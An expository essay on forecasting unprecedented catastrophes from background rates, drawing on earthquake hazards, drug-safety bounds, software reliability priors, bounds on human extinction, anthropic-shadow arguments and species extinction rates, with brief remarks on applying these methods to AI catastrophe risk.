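# Forecasting unprecedented catastrophes by comparison with background rates

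## What a background rate is and what it can say about an event that has never happened

A background rate is the number of events expected per unit of exposure under ordinary conditions. Examples are the number of earthquakes per century on a fault and the number of new cases of a disease per 100,000 people per year. Seismologists, epidemiologists and ecologists measure these rates partly to reason about events that have no record. Forecasters of catastrophes caused by AI systems also have no record to work from, and they can learn from the methods and mistakes of these older fields.

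Along the Pacific coast between northern California and southern British Columbia, the Juan de Fuca plate, a piece of ocean floor, pushes beneath North America on a fault called the Cascadia Subduction Zone. Most faults of this type have produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in historical times. Cascadia has produced none since written records began there, with the voyages of Juan Perez in 1774 and James Cook in 1778. Hyndman, Rogers and colleagues, in *Giant earthquakes beneath Canada's West coast*, add that two decades of dense seismograph coverage had detected no earthquake of any size on the fault, and that until recently many people believed there was little risk of a giant one.

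Geologists have since found traces of many such earthquakes. The US Geological Survey fact sheet *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025) reports at least 19 of magnitude 8 or more over roughly 10,000 years. It puts the average interval between ruptures of the whole fault, which reach about magnitude 9, at about 500 years. The last one struck on January 26, 1700, about seventy years before written records began on that coast.

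### Events, exposure, baselines and excess

Researchers must decide what counts as an event before they can calculate its rate. Epidemiologists call the criteria they use a case definition, and investigators apply them uniformly, according to the glossary of *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Changing the definition changes the rate. In southern Cascadia, counting only ruptures of the whole fault gives one event about every 500 years, while including smaller ruptures that break part of it gives one every 300 to 350 years.

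Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event to occur. For earthquakes on a fault, it is usually time. For a disease, it is person-years, so a thousand people followed for one year count the same as five hundred followed for two. It can also be the amount of an activity, such as gas extraction. Vlek (2019) measured seismic activity per unit of gas extracted at Groningen in the Netherlands, where extraction causes earthquakes.

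Multiplying a background rate by the amount of exposure gives a baseline, the number of events to expect in a given period. A forecaster can also get a baseline by extending a past trend. Excess is the observed count minus the baseline, or divided by it. Suppose a nerve disorder strikes 2 people per 100,000 each year, and doctors follow 10 million people for 42 days after a vaccination. The exposure is about 1.15 million person-years and the baseline is 23 cases. Twenty-five cases would be unremarkable, even though all of them followed a vaccination, but 60 would warrant an investigation. A review from December 2025, *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring*, calls this comparison an observed-to-expected analysis.

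Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a large number of cases is more than expected. CDC uses "epidemic" only when there are more cases than expected. It uses "cluster" for cases grouped in place and time, whether or not they exceed the expected number, which investigators often don't know. A run of alarming news reports is a cluster in this sense until someone establishes the exposure, meaning the population and period in which the events could have occurred.

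### From a rate to a probability

The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is the Poisson model. It treats events as arriving independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Call the rate λ (lambda) and the exposure t. The expected count is then λt, and the probability of at least one event is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from working out the chance that nothing happens. Cut the period into a very large number n of short slices, each with the same small chance λt/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices shrink this approaches e^(−λt). Whatever remains is the chance of one event or more.

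For a magnitude 9 earthquake at Cascadia, λ is 1/500, or 0.002 per year. Over 50 years, about the lifetime of a typical building, the expected count is 0.002 × 50 = 0.1. The chance of no such earthquake is e^(−0.1), or 0.905, so the chance of at least one is 9.5%. USGS rounds this to 10%.

The expected count and the probability are close here only because both are small. Deep earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more shook the Puget Sound region in 1949, 1965 and 2001, an average interval of 26 years. At that rate, the expected count for 50 years is about 1.9, but the probability of at least one is 85%. These figures rest on two intervals, of 16 and 36 years, which USGS warns may not be representative. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* shows that an average of one earthquake a year gives only a 63% chance of at least one in any particular year, because some years have several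 and others have none.

Under the model, a great earthquake is as likely the day after the last one as it is three centuries later. USGS considers this assumption probably wrong for a single fault, where strain has to build up again after each rupture, but reasonable for many faults taken together or where the dates of past earthquakes are uncertain. A model that accounts for the time since Cascadia's last great earthquake, in 1700, raises the 50-year probability there from 10% to 15%.

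Clustering has the opposite effect. When events come in bursts, the same long-run number of events leaves more periods with none. *Risk implications of Poisson assumptions and declustering* (2025) tested this with simulated Californian earthquakes. Scrambling their times, so that aftershocks no longer followed main shocks, raised the probability of at least one loss above a given size. A Poisson calculation can therefore be too high or too low, and telling which requires some knowledge of the process that produces the events.

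### Three meanings of "never observed"

An event may be absent from a record because it is impossible, because it is too rare to be expected in a record of that length, or because it became possible only recently, so most of the record covers a time when it could not have happened.

Cascadia's magnitude 9 earthquakes are so rare that the written record contains none. If they occur once every 500 years on average, the expected number in about 250 years of records is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 61%. If they were impossible, that chance would be 100%. Their absence from the record is therefore only weak evidence that they are impossible. A forecaster who began at even odds between "impossible" and "one every 500 years" would end at about 62% for "impossible" and 38% for "one every 500 years".

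Hyndman and colleagues describe how researchers settled the question with evidence other than counts of recorded earthquakes. The quiet record could mean that the plates had stopped converging, that they were sliding past each other smoothly, or that the fault was locked and storing strain. It was a fair guide to the hazard in the first two cases but badly misleading in the third. Folded and faulted young sediments on the sea floor and the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens were both signs that the plates were still converging. Researchers also found older marshes beneath the coastal marshes. The older ones had dropped abruptly and drowned, and many were covered by sand carried in by tsunamis. Satellite positioning showed that the coast was being squeezed at the rate expected above a locked fault.

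Earthquakes in the Groningen gas field are an example of an event that had become possible only recently. Scientists considered the northern Netherlands free of earthquakes until 1986, when instruments recorded a magnitude 2.8 event near a producing gas field, according to Muntendam-Bos, Hoedeman and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of induced seismicity in the Netherlands*. The first recorded earthquake in the large Groningen field followed in December 1991. The centuries of quiet before gas extraction were no evidence about earthquakes caused by extraction, because there had been no exposure. The early years of production were not much better as a guide, because extraction began in 1963, 28 years before the field's first recorded earthquake.

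No earthquake of magnitude 10 has ever been recorded. The largest on record, in Chile in 1960, reached 9.5 on a fault almost 1,000 miles long. USGS's *Can megaquakes really happen* rules out a magnitude 10 earthquake because magnitude depends on fault length, and no known fault is long enough; one that was would extend around most of the planet. Another USGS page, *Earthquakes, Megaquakes, and Movies*, calls a magnitude 10 earthquake theoretically possible but very unlikely. Both pages base their conclusions on the relation between fault length and magnitude. They don't use the absence of a magnitude 10 earthquake from the catalogue as evidence, and that absence would not be enough to support either conclusion.

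A judgment that an event is impossible is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster who writes for the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives two examples from nuclear weapons. Before the first test in 1945, the bomb's designers worried that the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They had no record of air that hot, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the reaction would lose energy too fast to sustain itself. They were right. But in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that only one isotope of lithium would contribute to the explosion. A second isotope also contributed, and the yield was 2.5 times what they expected.

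There is also no recorded case of a loss-of-control catastrophe, in which people cannot regain control of AI systems or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. That absence is consistent with the same three explanations. Such a catastrophe could already be possible but rare, it could become possible only with more capable systems, or something could rule it out.

### Four inferences from background rates

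De Neufville advises projecting the steps that would lead to an unprecedented event and comparing the event with similar but more routine ones, while accepting that the comparison is less useful when the events are less alike. Background rates make the comparison numerical. There are four main ways to use them, each with its own drawbacks.

- Bounding a rate from silence. If nothing has happened over a large amount of exposure, very high rates become implausible, and a forecaster can put a ceiling on the rate. This assumes that somebody would have recorded the event had it occurred, and that future exposure will be like past exposure.
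- Reading an excess as a sign of change. If the count runs well above the baseline, something about the process has probably shifted. This assumes that the baseline correctly gives the count that would have occurred without the shift, and that people are looking for events no harder than before.
- Extrapolating from small events to large ones. Using 20 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 to 5.4 around Puget Sound, USGS estimates that one of magnitude 6.5 or more occurs there about every 280 years, close to the 265 years that geological traces suggest. This assumes that one size-frequency relation, the rule for how quickly events become rarer as they grow, holds from the small events all the way up to the large ones. On the main Cascadia fault the method fails, because there are hardly any small earthquakes to extrapolate from.
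- Reasoning from precursors. A precursor is a lesser event or measurable change that raises the probability of a larger event. Slow slips on the fault have preceded great earthquakes in Japan and Chile. This inference assumes that the forecaster knows how often the supposed precursor occurs with nothing following it. Cascadia has a slow slip every 8 to 22 months, which at a steady pace means somewhere between 270 and 750 of them for each great earthquake, and USGS reports no known link between the two there.

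### Detecting a change and predicting a catastrophe

Earthquake records from the Groningen gas field show that the process behind a background rate can change. In the field's early years of activity, there were two to seven earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more each year. There were two in 2001, but 29 in both 2011 and 2013. Better instruments do not explain the rise, because the Dutch network could reliably detect earthquakes of that size across the region from 1995. Even with a generous baseline of seven a year, the Poisson chance of 29 or more in a year is below one in a billion. The true chance is higher because earthquakes cluster, but a single unusual swarm is a poor explanation for two such years.

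Muntendam-Bos and colleagues list successive estimates of the largest earthquake magnitude to expect from the field: 3.3 in 1993, 3.5 in 1995, 3.7 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2006. A 2013 study concluded that the statistics of the field's earthquakes could not set an upper limit, and that magnitude 5 could not be excluded. In 2016, when the field had some 25 years of recorded earthquakes, an expert panel weighted possible maximums from 4 to 7, with just under half the weight on 4.5 or less and about 16% on 6 or more.

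The largest earthquake at Groningen so far, in August 2012, measured 3.6 on the local magnitude scale and damaged buildings across the region without bringing them down. *Estimating the Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes in the Groningen Gas Field* (Bommer, van Elk and Zoback, 2024) reports that the Dutch government closed the field in October 2023, citing the threat of larger earthquakes if extraction continued. The decision may well have been sensible, but it relied on a judgement about the tail of the distribution, meaning the largest and rarest events, and the excess of small earthquakes was not enough by itself to support that judgement.

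To estimate the chance of a very large event from an excess of small ones, a forecaster must also assume something about how the two are related, for instance that the mix of sizes stays fixed. Ten times as many small earthquakes would then mean ten times as many large ones, up to the maximum size the rocks allow. This gives only the factor by which the rate of large earthquakes rises, so if the original rate is unknown, the new one is too. Sometimes even that factor is unjustified. USGS states that neither a rise nor a fall in worldwide earthquake activity is a positive sign that a large earthquake is imminent, because rates fluctuate anyway.

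### Stationarity

Every forecast above takes a rate from one period and applies it to another. This assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing events stays the same across both periods. Stationarity differs from the Poisson model's assumption that the process has no memory. If strain on a fault builds at a steady pace until the fault ruptures, the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one, but the process can still be stationary.

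There is a physical reason to accept stationarity at Cascadia. The plates converge at about 40 millimetres a year, and Hyndman and colleagues note that present plate motions match their long-term geological averages. How the fault releases its strain is still disputed, however. Eos' *Addressing Cascadia Subduction Zone Great Earthquake Recurrence* compares the familiar picture of a regular cycle with one in which earthquakes come in cascades separated by long lulls. If the second picture is right, the 500-year average may be accurate over 10,000 years but a poor guide to the next 50, which fall in either a cascade or a lull.

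The assumption failed at Groningen. Operators cut annual extraction from 54 billion cubic metres in 2013 to 20 billion in 2018, but Vlek found that the number of earthquakes per unit of gas extracted rose throughout 1991 to 2018. A rate measured in the 1990s, even one calculated per unit of gas, would have forecast too few later earthquakes.

Records can also change when the underlying process has not. The worldwide earthquake catalogue has been growing because there are more instruments. *Capturing the uncertainty of seismicity observations in earthquake rate estimates* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to divide a region's record into periods, determine the smallest magnitude reliably detected in each, and estimate the rate from each period's events above that threshold.

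One of the four inferences, reading an excess of events as a sign of change, is a test of whether the process is stationary. The other three depend on the assumption that the process, or at least the relation between small and large events or between precursors and what follows them, will stay the same. That assumption is hard to accept for AI because both the systems and their uses are changing quickly, and a rate measured on this year's systems may not describe next year's.

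## What can be inferred from a record with no catastrophe in it

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 300 people and none of them has a seizure. If the drug caused seizures in 1 patient in 20, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 in 10 million. If it caused them in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance would be 74%. A record with no seizures therefore makes the higher rate very implausible but is almost no evidence against the lower one. Statisticians have a simple rule for setting an upper limit on the rate.

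### The rule of three

Call the risk in each trial p, and suppose that n independent trials pass without an event. The probability of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 patients, the bound is 1 in 100. The Poisson model gives a bound of the same form, since e^(−λt) equals 0.05 when λ is about 3/t. A different confidence level changes only the numerator, which is 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

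The bound means that any higher rate would have left the record empty less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the rate, nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, which would depend on how plausible each rate was beforehand. Applied to about 250 years of written records at Cascadia, the rule gives a ceiling of one magnitude 9 earthquake every 83 years. The geological average is one every 500 years, so the ceiling is correct, but as an estimate it would be six times too high. Drug companies run into the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that regulators want them to use the rule for side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and that the resulting frequency can be higher than the real one.

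*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If doctors would have noticed only half of the seizures, 300 patients count as only 150, and the bound doubles to 1 in 50. If a seizure takes a year to develop and the trial lasted a month, the trial provides no evidence about the risk of seizures.

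### From a bound to a probability

To get a probability, a forecaster needs a prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without an event, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2), which is the chance of an event on the next trial. For the 300 patients, this chance is 1 in 302.

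Engineers of safety-critical software have worked on the same problem for decades, because their customers want assurance about failures that nobody has seen. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies Laplace's rule to development methods. If ten projects used a method and all ten met their reliability target, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will miss its target.

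For continuous exposure they use a gamma prior on the rate λ, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Roughly speaking, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen a events in b units of exposure. An empty record of length t₀ multiplies this density by e^(−λt₀), so the only change is that b becomes b + t₀. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of no event during a further period t, over the new distribution gives

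P(no event during t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

A uniform prior on the rate has a = 1 and b = 0. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, has a = 1/2 and b = 0, and puts more weight on low rates. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with the rate or the average time between events. After an empty record, the average rate is 1/t₀ under the uniform prior and 1/(2t₀) under the Jeffreys prior.

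Under the uniform prior, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀. Some aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing alone would give even odds of a billion more hours only after a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers need a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they must more or less believe before testing that the system will last the million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic conclusion still held. Cheap computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the simulation could be trusted.

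The prior can also make a short record very informative. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of new, certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. The rule of three would give a ceiling of 3 in 1,000 from the same flights. If the bad models instead crash once in 100,000 flights, the initial risk is about 1 in a million, and 1,000 safe flights hardly change it, because moderately bad possibilities are the hardest to exclude by experience.

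None of these priors assigns any probability to the event being impossible. Under a gamma prior, the probability that the event occurs approaches one as the forecast period grows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) instead reserves some probability for software with no faults. The chance of failure-free operation is then at least the probability that the software is fault-free, however long it runs. The probability that it is fault-free rises with every failure-free run and falls to zero after a single failure.

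### When exposure is growing

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors matters little for the next day or the next patient, since both give a small probability. It matters much more when the next period brings as much exposure as all of history so far (t = t₀), because the formula then gives a 50% chance of at least one event under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior.

| Exposure in the next period, compared with all exposure so far | Chance of at least one event, uniform prior | Chance of at least one event, Jeffreys prior |
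|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 5% |
| Equal | 50% | 29% |
| Three times | 75% | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% | 70% |

If exposure doubles every year, each year adds roughly as much exposure as all previous years combined. The forecast therefore stays near 50%, or 29%, for as long as no catastrophe occurs. With constant exposure, ten years without a catastrophe would have lowered it to 9% or 5%, respectively. People who count the years without a catastrophe will feel safer each year, although the risk in the coming year has not fallen. AI use is growing quickly, so forecasters of AI catastrophes face a version of this problem.

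A forecaster who allows that the event may be impossible gets a lower probability. For example, a forecaster might start at even odds that the event is impossible, and otherwise use a gamma prior that expects, on average, one event in a period as long as the record. The empty record then raises the probability of impossibility to two thirds, and the chance of an event in a further period of the same length is 11%. The same record can therefore support 50%, 29% or 11%, depending on the prior, and a count of zero is not enough to determine which is right.

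*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes controlling the exposure instead. An operator introduces a new type of system on a small scale and expands only as safe experience accumulates. By the formula above, expanding in steps of a tenth of past exposure keeps the risk in each step below 10% under either prior, while a tenfold expansion does not.

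### The bound on natural human extinction

The history of the human species is also an empty record, since it contains no extinction, and it is much longer than any test of software or drugs. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to study how likely natural causes are to end the species. The length of time humans have survived reflects every natural hazard, including those nobody has identified, whereas a sum of the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards might miss an unknown one.

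Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species reasonably well. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. Surviving that long is about a million times less likely at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year than at a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million, and ten times less likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

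This is the rule of three with other numerators. Dividing 2.3 by 200,000 gives 1 in 87,000, and dividing 13.8 by 200,000 gives 1 in 14,000. A uniform prior on the rate would give an average of 1 in 200,000. Starting the record earlier lowers the bounds:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Annual rate that makes survival a million times less likely |
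|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figures for the genus are a less reliable guide to our own species. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years.

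The other evidence mostly agrees with the bounds. The highest mammalian extinction rate the paper cites is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is far below 1 in 87,000 but above 1 in 870,000. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about every 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million.

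By one estimate, supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years. That is more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year would allow if every such eruption caused human extinction, so evidently not all of them do. Human communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and most of our great ape relatives show no sign of a population collapse at that time.

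The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined since our ancestors faced them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial general intelligence for this reason. A natural disease that modern travel spreads further is a mixed case. An estimate above 1 in 1,000 a year for extinction from such a disease implies that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right. The record for purely modern risks is too short to be reassuring. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and by the rule of three, 80 years without extinction gives an upper bound of about 1 in 27 a year.

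### The anthropic shadow

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises a well-known objection to counting our own survival as evidence. The paper applies it to the argument that planet-destroying events must be rare because life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years.

1. Only living observers can examine the record of their planet.
2. Those observers will therefore find that their planet has survived, whether such catastrophes are rare or common.
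3. An observation that people would make under every hypothesis cannot help them choose between the hypotheses.
4. So the survival of our planet is no evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

On this view, the average neighbourhood in space could be sterilised every 10,000 years, and we could simply be among the lucky exceptions.

Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence without this defect. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes, and we would be here to notice if one had. This doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and reach us with the first sign of it. They instead use the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it struck. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion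 years after the Big Bang, so they derive an upper limit of one sterilising event per billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objects that an asteroid or a black hole can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. For such hazards, planets that form early and late are equally likely to last long enough to produce observers, so the formation date is not evidence about the rate. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the date only for vacuum decay, which could have destroyed our region of space before Earth formed.

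Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extend the objection to disasters that people might survive. Let P be the probability of a supervolcanic eruption in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives one. Among worlds that still have people at the end of the period, the share with an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a probability P of 0.5, and humanity has a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it, then the catastrophe appears in only 1/11 of the histories that have survivors. Its real probability is 5.5 times as large. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could be alive to observe. They expect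 it to distort estimates for poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth.

### Does selection weaken the human extinction bound?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much the objection could matter. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. They then ask what a 200,000-year record implies, given that humans passed that step.

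They model the timing of that step in four ways, including as a single chance event with a constant rate, as a single event that becomes more likely over time, and as the last of several chance events in sequence. In the first model, the correction is small. Even if the step usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, the 1 in 14,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000. This is because the few species that became observers under a high extinction rate would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a shorter history than ours.

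In the fourth model, the step always takes a fixed time τ. Every species of observers has therefore existed for at least τ years, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 2,200. If τ is the full 200,000 years, there is no bound. The models with a rising rate or several steps approach this result when their parameters make early observers almost impossible.

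Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model as far too confident. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has less than a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts luck on that scale has no good reason to rule out that observers could, with similar luck, have appeared early. Archaeology also suggests that the timing could have varied. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa dates back 164,000 years.

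*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that no correction was needed. Thomas imagines a Martian named Jill, whose survival never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She learns that life on Earth has lasted many generations, with a certain frequency of eruptions and none that killed everybody. She can plainly use this to estimate how often eruptions happen. A human named Jack has the same history. The only relevant difference is that Jack could not have observed an eruption that killed everybody, and Thomas argues that what Jack might have observed has no bearing on what his actual evidence supports.

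The mathematics of the supervolcano example bears this out. Suppose n periods contained k eruptions, and life survived them all. The probability of a particular history of this kind is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The chance of surviving all k eruptions, Q^k, does not depend on P, so it cannot favour one value of P over another. The best-supported value of P is k/n, the frequency of eruptions in the record, just as the best-supported chance of heads for a coin is the fraction of tosses that landed heads.

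If Jack already knew that P was 0.5, he would be right to apply the factor of 5.5 and expect survivors to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. It doesn't follow that someone who finds 1 eruption in 11 periods should put P at 0.5. At that value, life would have had only a 0.14% chance of lasting 11 periods, compared with 39% if P were 1/11. Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate. The long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and it exactly cancels the tendency of survivors to have seen few of them.

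The numbered argument also goes wrong here. Observers are more likely to exist on this planet after so long if catastrophes are rare, and step 3 leaves that out. This matters even though anyone who examines the record will find that their planet has survived.

Thomas finds the same omission in the four observer models. They assume that humans became observers before dying out, and use only the length of the record as further evidence. But humans were more likely to reach that point if extinction is rare. Once the calculation includes this, the timing of the step contributes only a factor that is the same for every extinction rate, which leaves the original e^(−μt). The bound then holds even in the fixed-time model. For vacuum decay, the same reasoning allows the rule of three to be applied directly to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, with no special argument from Earth's formation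 date. This gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

Thomas's case seems stronger, but it relies on a choice that philosophers still dispute. He holds that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, when they know who they are. One could instead start from complete ignorance about which person one is. Learning "I am Jack" would then favour worlds with fewer people, because Jack is a larger share of the population there. Since fatal eruptions affect how many people ever live, someone who reasons this way may arrive at a different estimate of P. But Jill would have to make the same adjustment, even though no eruption on Earth could have prevented her from existing.

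## Current extinctions compared with the fossil record

More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so ecologists have plenty of events from which to measure a background rate. Mass extinctions, which they want to forecast, are much rarer. Palaeontologists recognise five in the past 540 million years or so, the latest 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck and the dinosaurs other than birds died out. Many biologists think people are now causing a sixth. Their argument starts from the fact that species are dying out much faster than the background rate.

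### Extinctions per million species-years

Ecologists usually measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. One species that exists for one year adds one species-year. If biologists follow 10,000 species for 100 years, they observe 1 million species-years, so at a rate of 1 E/MSY they would expect one extinction. At 0.1 E/MSY, they would expect one about every 1,000 years. At 100 E/MSY, they would expect about 100 in the century, or 1% of the species.

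Pimm, Jenkins and colleagues (2014), in *The biodiversity of species and their rates of extinction, distribution, and protection*, calculate modern extinction rates by following species from the date on which taxonomists described them. Of the 1,230 bird species described after 1900, 13 are now extinct or possibly extinct. The 1,230 species had accumulated 98,334 species-years, an average of 80 years each, which gives a rate of 132 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). This method leaves out species that died out before taxonomists described them, such as the dodo. Across several groups of animals and plants, it gives an average of about 100 E/MSY.

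### Two ways to estimate the background rate

Fossils give the most direct evidence of how often species died out before people affected them. If the extinction rate is constant, it equals one divided by the average lifespan of a species. The National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) cites thirteen fossil studies in which species last one to a few million years. An average lifespan of 1 million years corresponds to 1 extinction per million species-years (E/MSY), and an average of 4 million years corresponds to 0.25 E/MSY.

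Estimates of the background extinction rate vary widely between groups. In *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011) found an average of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) for mammals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this figure to check their bound on human extinction. Another method gives 0.4 E/MSY for mammals. Most fossil studies count genera, which are groups of closely related species, because fossil species are hard to tell apart. Pimm, Jenkins and colleagues list 0.165 genus extinctions per million genus-years for mammals, 0.06 for whales and dolphins, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for several groups of marine invertebrates.

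A genus survives until its last species dies, so these figures could be too low for species. Pimm, Jenkins and colleagues expect the rates for genera and species to be broadly similar, because many genera contain only one species and the species in larger genera often share the same weaknesses. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues argue in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020) that rates for genera are bound to underestimate those for species.

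Biologists can also estimate extinction rates from the family trees of living species, reconstructed from DNA. Suppose species split at a rate λ and die out at a rate μ. For each past date, biologists count the lineages that have living descendants and plot the logarithm of the count against time. Over most of the tree, the slope is λ − μ. Near the present it should steepen towards λ, because the youngest lineages have not yet had time to die out. The difference between the two slopes is the extinction rate, μ.

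In one large compilation, 80% of the curves bent the other way, which implies an extinction rate of zero, but fossils rule that out. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) selected data to avoid known problems with the method and used simulations to test how violating its assumptions would affect the results. Their median estimates ranged from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY.

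"Estimating the Normal Background Rate of Species Extinction" supports a background rate near 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) with estimates of net diversification, the speciation rate minus the extinction rate, which is easier to measure than either rate alone. Median estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 new species per million species-years. The paper reports no widespread decline in the number of species before humans, and concludes that the average extinction rate is below the average rate of net diversification. But growth in the number of species implies only that extinction is slower than speciation. A group with 1.1 new species and 1 extinction per million species-years also has a net diversification rate of 0.1, so the estimates are compatible with a background rate of 1 E/MSY as well as 0.1.

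Fossils and family trees disagree partly because they measure different things. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, point out that a species can vanish from the fossil record while its lineage survives. It may split into two new species, or gradually change until palaeontologists give it a new name. If β is the share of splits in which the parent species disappears and λₐ is the rate at which species change into new ones without splitting, the fossil extinction rate is

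μ* = μ + λβ + λₐ

For example, if μ is 0.1, λ is 0.2, β is one half and λₐ is 0.1, the fossil rate is 0.3, three times the rate from a family tree, even though neither contains an error. Silvestro and colleagues compared rates from fossils and trees for nine groups. The rates agreed in three groups under the standard model and in eight under a model that allowed for these differences. Most species that people have wiped out, such as the dodo, left no descendants, so μ is the better comparison for modern extinctions, although it is harder to measure.

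### How the background rate changes the ratio

Pimm, Russell and colleagues, in *The future of biodiversity* (1995), put recent extinction rates at 100 to 1,000 times their pre-human levels. The usual benchmark at the time was 1 extinction per million species-years (E/MSY). By 2015, work by Pimm, Jenkins and colleagues and by De Vos and colleagues had lowered it to 0.1, so a modern rate of about 100 E/MSY went from 100 to 1,000 times background. Pimm said in a Brown University announcement (2014) that this made the current crisis "much worse by comparison", though the lower benchmark did not change the number of species known to be extinct.

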